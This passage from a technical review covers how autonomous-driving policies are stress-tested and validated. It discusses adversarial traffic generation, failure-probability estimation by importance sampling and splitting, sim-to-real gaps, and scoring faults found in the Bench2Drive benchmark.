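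*Learning from Risk* includes a comparison with random changes that shows why such controls matter. In its method, a network first generates ordinary traffic from recordings. A language model then uses a description of the scene to set how strongly to push the traffic towards a short time to collision, a narrow gap at the side or sharp steering. Wang and colleagues counted a scenario as a "long-tail" event if it passed thresholds for three risk measures at once.

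With the language model, 22.8 per cent of scenarios met this standard, up from 17.0 per cent for the unmodified traffic. With random changes to acceleration and lane-change timing, 21.6 per cent did. The team reports 120 trials in CARLA. If the percentages come from those trials, each has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the language model's 1.2-point advantage over random changes could easily be chance. The language model kept the traffic slightly more realistic than the random changes did, by the team's measures.

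The collision rates are also hard to use, because a test that nearly every drive fails can't separate a good policy from a bad one. The car crashed in 97.1 per cent of the most challenging scenarios and in 96.2 per cent of the "relatively safe" ones.

### Training on the failures

Developers usually want to train on the failures a search finds. With reward training, the policy can practise in the new scenarios directly. Behaviour cloning needs an expert or a planning program to supply the correct response, because no human has driven in the newly generated scenarios.

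A fixed set of failures loses its value as the policy improves, so some developers train the policy and the adversary in turns. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces a system of this kind called ADV-0. Its adversary chooses a path y for another vehicle with a probability proportional to

p_traffic(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

where p_traffic(y) is the path's probability in a model of ordinary traffic and J(y) is the return the policy would earn against it. The constant τ sets how aggressive the adversary is. Suppose an ordinary path has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the policy with a return of 50, while a cut-in has a probability of 0.1 and leaves it with 45. The adversary picks the cut-in 23 per cent of the time if τ = 5 and 94 per cent of the time if τ = 1. Because it attacks the whole return, it also finds failures without a crash, such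 as a car that stalls at a junction.

The developers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms in different kinds of traffic. The table gives average crash rates in replayed traffic and against SAGE, an attack generator that none of these policies had trained with.

| Traffic during training | Crashes in replayed traffic | Crashes against SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 20.9% | 33.9% |
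| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT, an earlier adversary | 18.3% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 26.3% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less often, both against an unfamiliar adversary and in ordinary recorded traffic, and completed more of their routes. The improvement therefore didn't come only from learning one opponent's habits or driving more slowly. In dangerous scenes taken from real recordings, with reactive traffic, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds for these policies, compared with 0.59 seconds for policies trained on replayed traffic. But a policy that crashes in 16 per cent of replayed scenes is still far from safe, and these experiments can't show how the method would affect a policy that rarely crashes.

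Fine-tuning with rewards against ADV-0's adversary also cut the crash rates of two learned planners, PlanTF from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent and SMART from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent. Neither planner was also fine-tuned with rewards in ordinary traffic for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than the adversary.

The developers also prove a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic, assuming that real traffic stays close enough to their traffic model. It equals the return against the adversary minus

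(γ√2 / (1 − γ)) × V_max × √D

where V_max is the largest possible value of the return and D measures how far the adversary's traffic departs from the model. With γ = 0.99 and a small departure of D = 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V_max. The bound then guarantees nothing, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

Scenarios used for training are no longer an independent test. A policy may pass them because it has learned those scenes, while the underlying weakness remains. Developers need to hold back some failures from training, ideally whole types of failure, or run a new search on the retrained policy.

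### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search may have run too few simulations or used a poor method. Lee and colleagues contrast such searches with formal verification, which can prove that a system never breaks a stated rule. Verification has to cover every possible state, so engineers can usually apply it only to simplified models or to parts of a system.

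A tester can check the search by planting a fault in the policy. For example, the tester could make the policy ignore pedestrians who are still on the pavement, as Koren and colleagues' car did, and run the same search with the same number of simulations. If the search misses the planted fault, finding nothing in the real policy is only weak evidence that the policy has no such faults. If the search finds it, it can probably find others of that kind, but it may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

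Even a successful search does not show how often a policy fails. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. They warn that the search can settle on a less likely failure, in which case the bound does not hold. The bound also applies only to individual sequences. If the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but a million different sequences are about as likely, the policy fails about once in 1,000 drives. Estimating a failure rate takes a different kind of sampling, such as the method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

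## Estimating how often a policy fails

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to let the policy drive in ordinary conditions and count its failures. Even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the probability.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes n independent drives without a failure. If each drive fails with probability P, the chance of a clean record is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of P that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of a record this good:

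(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

When P is small, (1 − P)ⁿ is close to e^(−nP), so nP = ln 20 ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 drives without a failure, a tester can rule out failure probabilities above 1 in 1,000 at this confidence level, though the true probability may be far lower.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, treated each mile as a trial. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting the bound 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is about 4.74/n.

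The table gives their results for three kinds of event, all at 95 per cent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, for comparison | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
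| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, accepts this arithmetic but questions why the fleet should be so small. If 100,000 cars each drove at the same speed for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million in about five months, but a company would have to put all 100,000 cars on public roads before it had the evidence those miles would provide.

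The calculation also assumes that all the miles come from the same policy. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but updates its software every 25 million miles. The latest version has driven only 25 million miles, which gives a bound of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, 11 times the human rate. To count the earlier miles, the company must assume that no update made the policy more dangerous. That assumption is hard to justify for a retrained network, whose behaviour may change in situations the developers did not mean to affect.

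### The cost of random simulation

In plain random simulation, the tester draws N situations from a model of ordinary traffic and divides the number of failures by N. The relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value, is

√((1 − P) / (NP)) ≈ 1/√(NP)

If a policy fails with probability P on each run, the expected number of failures in N runs is NP. When failures are rare, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(NP), so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If one situation in a million leads to a failure, the tester needs about 100 million runs. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles for estimating a fatality rate comes from the same reasoning, since a 95 per cent confidence interval of 20 per cent either way requires about 96 deaths.

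At one second of computing per run, 100 processors would finish 100 million runs in about 12 days. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), simulations with camera images ran about 15 times slower. At that rate the same runs would take nearly six months, and each retrained version of the policy would need a new set.

### Importance sampling

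Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and corrects for this in the calculation. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the modified traffic. The tester draws N situations from q and computes

estimate of P = (1/N) × [w(x₁)I(x₁) + … + w(x_N)I(x_N)], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the drive fails and 0 otherwise. If a certain cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the modified traffic, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Averaged over many repetitions of the test, the estimate equals P, provided that q(x) is above zero for every failing situation that ordinary traffic can produce.

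Take the policy that fails once in a million runs, and suppose that the modified traffic makes it fail in a tenth of them. If all the failures have the same weight w, then 0.1 × w must equal 0.000001, so w is 0.00001. The only uncertainty is in the number of failures, which gives a relative error of

√(0.9 / (0.1 × N)) = 3/√N

This falls to 10 per cent at N = 900, compared with 100 million runs of random simulation.

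The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in ordinary traffic. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give the exact answer, but nobody can construct this q without already knowing P.

### Unequal weights and missing failures

The figure of 900 runs depends on the equal weights. Suppose the modified traffic still causes failures in a tenth of runs, but of two kinds. Cut-ins cause failures in 9.9 per cent of runs, each with a weight of 0.000001. Pedestrians stepping into the road cause failures in 0.1 per cent of runs, each with a weight of 0.0009. The failure probability is still about one in a million, but pedestrians now account for 90 per cent of it.

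There is a 41 per cent chance that no pedestrian failure appears in 900 runs. If none appears, the tester gets an estimate of about one in 10 million, which is ten times too low. The calculated error is still about 10 per cent because all the observed failures have the same weight, so the tester has no warning that the estimate is wrong. Reducing the true relative error to 10 per cent takes about 81,000 runs.

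If the modified traffic contains no pedestrians, extra runs make the result more misleading. The estimate settles at the wrong value, one in 10 million, while its calculated error keeps shrinking.

One precaution is to use ordinary traffic for a tenth of the runs, so that every situation can occur and no weight can exceed 10. But if only these ordinary runs contain pedestrians, a pedestrian failure will appear about once in 11 million runs. The estimate is still correct on average over many repeated tests, but any single test of practical size will almost certainly miss these failures. A search method such as adaptive stress testing can help identify kinds of failure that the modified traffic should include.

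### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods avoid weights by reaching the rare event through a chain of less rare ones. The tester chooses a measure of danger and a series of thresholds, the last of which is the failure itself. If a tenth of the drives that reach each threshold go on to reach the next, six thresholds are enough for a one-in-a-million failure:

P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

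The procedure is:

1. Simulate several thousand drives in ordinary traffic and record the share that reach the first threshold.
2. Save the state of the simulator at the moment each of these drives reaches it.
3. Start several thousand new drives from the saved states, with fresh random events from then on, and record the share that reach the next threshold.
4. Repeat until drives reach the failure, then multiply the shares.

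If the runs were independent, 5,400 per stage would give a relative error of about 10 per cent. In practice, the error is larger because drives that start from the same saved state have the same history up to that point.

| Method | Runs needed for 10 per cent relative error when P is one in a million |
|---|---|
| Random simulation | 100 million |
| Importance sampling with equal weights | 900 |
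| Importance sampling with the unequal weights above | 81,000 |
| Splitting with six independent stages | 32,400 |

Splitting works badly if the measure of danger does not rise before the failure. In the earlier crosswalk example, the car hit the pedestrian only after its sensor missed them at two checks in a row. Distance to the pedestrian is a poor measure there, because after one second it is 20 metres if the sensor missed the first check and 22 metres if it did not. A better measure is how much room the car would have left if it braked now. This is 17.5 metres at the start, 7.5 after one miss and less than zero after two. Copying the drives with 7.5 metres left gives the second miss many more chances to occur.

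### An early test on a simulated motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling on two learned policies, one that relied mainly on a laser scanner and one that also used camera images. Each drove among five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. A drive counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small fraction of a second.

To model ordinary traffic, the researchers trained several networks to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic and used the differences between the networks to represent different driving styles. They chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The cross-entropy method, described in the previous section, then made this traffic more dangerous by making the cars behind the tested car about 20 per cent faster and boxing it in.

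The modified traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as random simulation. For the laser-scanner policy at the strictest threshold, the results were:

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Dangerous drives per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Random simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Random simulation | 1.3 million | 12.4 | 3.1 |

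However, learning the modified traffic took another 500,000 runs. Random simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million, so importance sampling saved no runs here. It saves runs when failures are rarer or when the same modified traffic can be reused for several tests.

For the camera policy, O'Kelly and colleagues needed only 20,000 runs to learn the modified traffic. Importance sampling gave a lower estimate than random simulation at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 190 and 432 dangerous drives per million, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons are not independent because the thresholds overlap, but importance sampling would give low estimates like these if it missed a few heavily weighted failures.

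### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous events makes training harder as well as testing. The training algorithm averages over many samples of driving to decide how to adjust the network. Samples of ordinary driving add random noise to this average and almost nothing that would make the car safer.

Let ρ be the share of samples that come from critical situations. Liu and Feng prove that the average over all samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance it would have if the algorithm ignored the contributions of ordinary samples. If one sample in a million is critical, the standard deviation is at least 1,000 times as large. They assume that ordinary samples produce adjustments as large as critical ones do, which they consider most realistic early in training.

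The network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, so developers can't solve the problem by keeping only the crashes.

Random simulation needs many drives to estimate how often rare failures happen, and importance sampling becomes unreliable on long drives because they have so many variables. The weight of a drive is the product of one factor per step. If the factors are independent and their average square is 1.1, the average squared weight after 100 steps is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. Liu and Feng attribute to this growth the fact that most importance-sampling tests covered only short scenarios with few road users.

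The problem gets worse as policies improve. Halving the failure probability doubles the number of random runs needed.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, limited how much the weights varied by changing as little of the traffic's behaviour as possible. The surrounding vehicles drove normally except at selected moments, when a trained network could make one of them attempt a dangerous manoeuvre. Every other moment contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight.

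They trained this network only on critical moments by removing the uneventful steps and joining the rest. In a simpler task, where the network just had to make the tested car crash, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on that task. In the full method, crashes with larger weights brought a larger penalty, so the network learned to avoid the few very large weights that can ruin an estimate.

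The table compares the number of drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. On the physical tracks, a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual vehicles.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
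| Physical highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Physical urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic. But on the 400-metre highway, the same trained traffic also made testing a second vehicle model about 1,000 times faster, so testers can train the traffic once and use it for several systems.

The track results depend on very few drives. A type of crash that occurs in 1 per cent of the modified drives has a 31 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 117 such drives. In simulation, when Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Collecting the training data with a fixed behaviour solved this.

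They describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that the estimates on average equal the crash rate in the simulated ordinary traffic. They checked this for the 400-metre highway with about 234 million ordinary simulated drives. The estimates apply to real roads only if the simulated traffic, which was based on recorded human driving, is realistic. The tests varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather.

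### The October 2026 behavioural safety assessment

Researchers from the same group later built a complete assessment for outside testers, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The assessment makes traffic more dangerous with a technique from *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). At critical moments, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The simulator judges danger using a model of a human driver instead of the tested system, so it may not increase the frequency of situations that are difficult only for the tested system.

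Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how often drivers make serious mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance, at every step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then scaled the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crashes resembled real ones, using the formula

simulated rate of crash type k = A(k,1) × I(1) + A(k,2) × I(2) + …

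A(k,i) is the contribution of error i to crash type k, and I(i) is the scaling factor for that error. The formula assumes that the number of crashes an error causes changes in proportion to the error. This holds only for small changes, so each factor was kept between 0.5 and 2 and the process was repeated.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 2.93 crashes per million miles in this traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. They had adjusted the errors to fit crash statistics, which makes the match weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic.

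Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, was then tested on about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban track. It crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 330 miles, which is roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan's crash records. Crash records miss many minor collisions, and Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that the true number of crashes in the United States is about twice the reported number. If Michigan's records miss the same share, Autoware.Universe's crash rate is still about 500 times the human rate.

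Autoware crashed so often that random simulation would have been enough, since it would produce 100 crashes in only about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, 100 crashes would take about 33 million miles. The method would be most useful for such a system, but the assessment did not include one.

The crash rate also leaves out perception faults, because the testers gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it. It includes crashes in which Autoware had the right of way, such as collisions with cars that forced their way into a roundabout. Human crash records include such cases too. To find out how many of Autoware's crashes a careful driver would have avoided, the testers would need to replay each crash with a reference driver, in a check like that of Xiao and colleagues.

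The drives also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the testers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car facing a red light because its prediction of other cars' movements did not account for traffic lights.

A separate part of the assessment tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, with 33 to 99 cases per skill, each run three times. Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once, and it passed six. It had collisions in 79 per cent of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in 2.6 per cent of unprotected left turns.

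Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, but if these were a random sample, its failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent. Liu and colleagues aim for 95 per cent confidence that a system has a skill. They test more of the difficult cases and assume that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones, which may not be true of a neural network.

They also tried two of the skills on a physical track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten cases, but by the same reasoning its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. They present these runs as a demonstration that the method works with real cars, not as a measure of Tesla's safety.

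### Whether the assumed traffic is right

All the simulation methods depend on p(x), the assumed distribution of situations. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their failure probability is meaningful only as far as this distribution can be estimated. If pedestrians in the earlier example step into the road three times as often as the tester assumed, the true failure probability is 2.8 in a million instead of 1. An estimate with a calculated error of 10 per cent would then be too low by a factor of nearly three.

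Smaller details of traffic also affect the estimated crash rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of one car circling a roundabout while another is about to enter. If the distances between such cars in the simulator don't follow the real distribution, the estimate can be too low, even if each car moves realistically.

With importance sampling, a tester can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on such assumptions without running more simulations. The tester replaces p(x) with another plausible distribution, recalculates the weights and gets a new estimate. This works only if the modified traffic included enough of the situations that the new distribution makes more common. A range of estimates from several plausible distributions would be more informative than a single estimate with a small margin of error.

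Choosing the plausible distributions still requires data, but recordings of human drivers don't show how people behave around an automated car. Rare behaviour is also as hard to measure in recordings as rare failures are in simulation. If a manoeuvre occurs once in a million miles, researchers would have to record about 100 million miles to estimate its frequency with a relative error of 10 per cent.

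Simulation saves the most data when a crash requires a combination of more common events. If two events each occur on 1 in 1,000 drives, 100,000 recorded drives are enough to estimate each frequency with an error of 10 per cent. Multiplying the two frequencies gives a probability of one in a million, with an error of about 14 per cent. But this assumes that the events are independent. In the crosswalk example, the missed detections would not be independent if low sun caused them.

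## How far simulated driving tests can be trusted

Even if a tester gets the mix of situations right, a simulated failure rate can be wrong because the car drives differently in the simulator than on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong result. In a false alarm, the policy fails in simulation but would have succeeded on the road, so engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist. In a case of false confidence, the policy passes in simulation but would fail on the road. Either can come from errors in the simulated sensor images, vehicle or other road users, or in the scoring.

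### One car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They built a digital copy of the car and the tracks, then ran matched tests in four modes:

- In pure simulation, software supplied both the images and the car's motion.
- With the vehicle in the loop, the real car moved but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
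- In mixed reality, the real car used its own sensors, and software inserted virtual obstacles into the readings.
- In the real test, the car, sensors and obstacles were all physical.

The team tested two driving systems. One was a camera-based neural network trained by behaviour cloning on 50 real laps. The other used a depth sensor to find obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

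| Test | Driving system | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Either system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Depth sensor and planner | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
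| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Simulation made the camera network look worse than it was in one room and better than it was in the other, so a fixed safety margin can't correct both errors.

The images seem to have caused the false alarms. The network failed at the bend with simulated images, even when it controlled the real car, but never with real ones. When the team bypassed the other system's depth sensor and gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation, so its earlier failures in reality came from perception.

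The samples are small. If the second system were equally likely to fail in both modes, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The obstacles also never moved. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, but each run needs a real car and a track, so it can't replace millions of simulated drives.

### Sensor images

Simulators such as CARLA use a game engine to draw images from 3D models. The engine can render the scene from any position, so the tested car can go anywhere, but the images don't look much like photographs. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this difference by rebuilding 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and adding traffic from 800 recorded scenes.

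Policies can be sensitive to the remaining difference between simulated and real images. In *PCLA-Bridge*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026) fed real camera images from nuScenes to a policy trained in CARLA. The policy steered correctly into a left turn but applied almost no throttle.

A second approach reconstructs a 3D scene from the recordings of a real drive. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes NuRec, which does this, and AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that runs closed-loop tests. The images are more realistic, but the reconstruction has gaps in areas the original cameras didn't capture. Waymo (2026) notes that the scenes break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. This is a particular problem for recovery tests, which deliberately move the car off its path. Smaller visual differences matter too. In *BridgeSim*,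 changing only the images sharply raised planning errors.

World models avoid the gaps by generating new sensor data from what they learned in training. Waymo's model, announced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera images and lidar (laser scanner) data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other road users, and can replay an event to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded. The simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

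The British company Wayve has a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that generates video of common and rare driving scenarios. Wayve launched its successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025 for evaluating end-to-end driving systems (James, 2025, *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, according to the trade site EVMagz.

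A world model that generates each frame from its own earlier frames can accumulate errors over a drive, much as a policy does. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) identify drift over long sequences and hallucinated content as open problems. Waymo also says that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations.

Little evidence has been published to validate simulated driving tests. Waymo's announcement shows example scenes but gives no figures comparing simulated and real drives. Waymo also can't check simulations of events its fleet has never observed against its own recordings. *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, an online overview, reports that GAIA-3's simulated tests closely mirror real ones and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell by a factor of five. A lower rejection rate may mean that more of the generated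 tests are usable, but it doesn't establish that a policy that fails a test in simulation would also fail it on a road.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, calls a simulator realistic if the system drives similarly in simulation and in reality when it meets exactly the same situation. This standard is more useful than visual quality.

A network can produce matching outputs for real and synthetic images while using different parts of them. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested three networks for this problem in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels that changed. They then compared the maps for real photographs with those for synthetic versions from ten image generators.

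Neither similar appearance nor similar output reliably predicted similar maps. A network might, for example, steer by lane markings in the photograph and by an artefact in the sky in the synthetic version. The two steering angles could agree on an ordinary road but differ once snow covered the markings. Safaei and colleagues tested single frames, so their results don't show how often such a mismatch changes the outcome of a drive.

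### Vehicle dynamics

The same command can move a real car and a simulated one differently. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to differences in wheelbase, steering ratio, control delays and tyre grip. In the model-car experiment, identical steering commands gave the simulated car a turning radius 45 per cent too small on left turns and 14 per cent too small on right turns. The 2025 team suspects that the digital copy had been calibrated on right turns.

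Calibration can reduce these errors. After about 30 minutes of calibration, Huang and colleagues converted the outputs of a CARLA-trained policy into physical commands for a full-size Ford van. The van then followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs, although the policy had not been trained on real driving data. This was a proof of concept, and it did not test whether the policy would fail in the same situations in the van as in the simulator.

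Errors in how a simulator models the car's motion matter most when the car has little room to spare. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking 15 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulator uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car stops after 12.5 metres. If a wet road allows only 3, the car needs 16.7 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 3.2 metres per second. With 30 metres available, the car would stop in time in both cases. A simulator can therefore match real outcomes on nearly all ordinary drives and still be wrong about emergencies.

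### Other road users

Log replay preserves what people really did, but it becomes less realistic as soon as the tested car departs from what the original driver did. Suppose a recorded car is following 20 metres behind the tested car, both at 15 metres per second. The tested car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a hazard that the original driver ignored. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the tested car after about 3.7 seconds. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped 5 metres behind it. In a large share of BC-SAC's failures, replayed traffic hit the tested car, and many of these may be cases like this.

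Log replay can also make a test too easy. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human driver merge, the replayed car will slow down again for the tested policy, even if the policy arrives late or pulls out without warning. Recordings made from a car can miss road users who were hidden from its sensors but would be visible from the tested car's new position. Yu and colleagues used cameras mounted high above the intersections to reduce this problem.

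They still chose log replay over reactive traffic, partly to save computation in crowded scenes and partly because they consider current reactive models immature. These models often imitate recorded paths instead of acting on what each simulated driver could see, and they can become unstable at busy intersections. No robust criteria exist for judging whether the simulated interactions are realistic.

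The success of a risky manoeuvre in simulation depends on how the reactive model makes other drivers respond. If they always brake for a car that cuts in, a policy can score well by doing so, as with the self-play policies that relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. A reasonable merge may end in a collision if the simulated drivers respond only to vehicles already in their lane. Testers can run the same scenario with log replay and several reactive models, then examine the drives whose outcomes change. To check a rear-end collision, they can replace the car behind with a reference driver.

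### Errors in the score

Even with a perfect simulator, the test software can credit the policy with driving it didn't do. In *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), Aghajanzadeh and colleagues traced one such fault in Bench2Drive to the controller that turns planned paths into steering.

The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the policy's planned path, and another towards the next point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames. This switch can correct the drift that closed-loop tests are supposed to expose and can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

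The route points were also misplaced. The next point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but the median distance in the test was 65 metres for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. In the test, the point also jumped forward by tens of metres at a time. The policy could therefore receive a command to turn at a different place than in training.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the two faults one after the other and tested the policies on ten routes. They also tested a baseline that used no sensor data, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points.

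| Policy | Default Driving Score | Policy always does its own steering | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Under the default settings, two well-known policies, UniAD and VAD, scored within 5 points of a car that could see nothing. Without the controller's help, UniAD lost almost two-thirds of its score and completed no routes successfully, while VAD's score hardly changed.

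Ten routes are too few to make small differences meaningful. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 across all 220 routes. Wang and colleagues list its published score as 45.8, so the effect may be smaller on the full benchmark than on the ten routes. Of the eight models in the study, only UniAD and VAD used the faulty controller.

Bench2Drive's comfort score can rise when a car gets stuck. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts the share in which acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits. A stationary car always passes, so if a car drives for 20 seconds, half of them comfortably, and then gets stuck for 60 seconds, it passes 70 of 80 segments and scores 88 per cent. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians. This made the rates 57 times too large, so the code marked almost all actual driving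 as uncomfortable.

The corrected version divides the route into 100 equal distances, so a car earns nothing for waiting.

| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 25% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
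| TFv6 | 20% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

The original comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Fixing the calculation errors alone reduced the correlation to 0.66, and measuring by distance reduced it to 0.06. The original and corrected rankings are almost unrelated (ρ is about −0.14).

The correction also changes a conclusion about how driving skill relates to comfort. With the original score, policies that drove better appeared to give less comfortable rides (a correlation of −0.73). With the corrected score and after adjusting for speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no clear relation, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest one. CaRL, the only reward-trained policy, gave the most comfortable ride for its speed, although its reward had no term for comfort.

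They point out a further flaw in HUGSIM, the simulator that Rowe and colleagues used to compare training methods. It scores the paths the policy plans rather than the path the car drives. Rowe and colleagues' results may therefore not reflect errors the car makes in following a plan.

### Whether rankings survive an imperfect simulator

Developers often hope that a simulator will rank policies correctly even if its absolute scores are wrong. This works if the errors affect all the policies about equally. If e_A and e_B are the simulator's errors for policies A and B, then

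simulated score of A − simulated score of B = true difference + (e_A − e_B)

Equal errors cancel. They are more likely to be similar for two versions of one network than for policies with different sensors or training.

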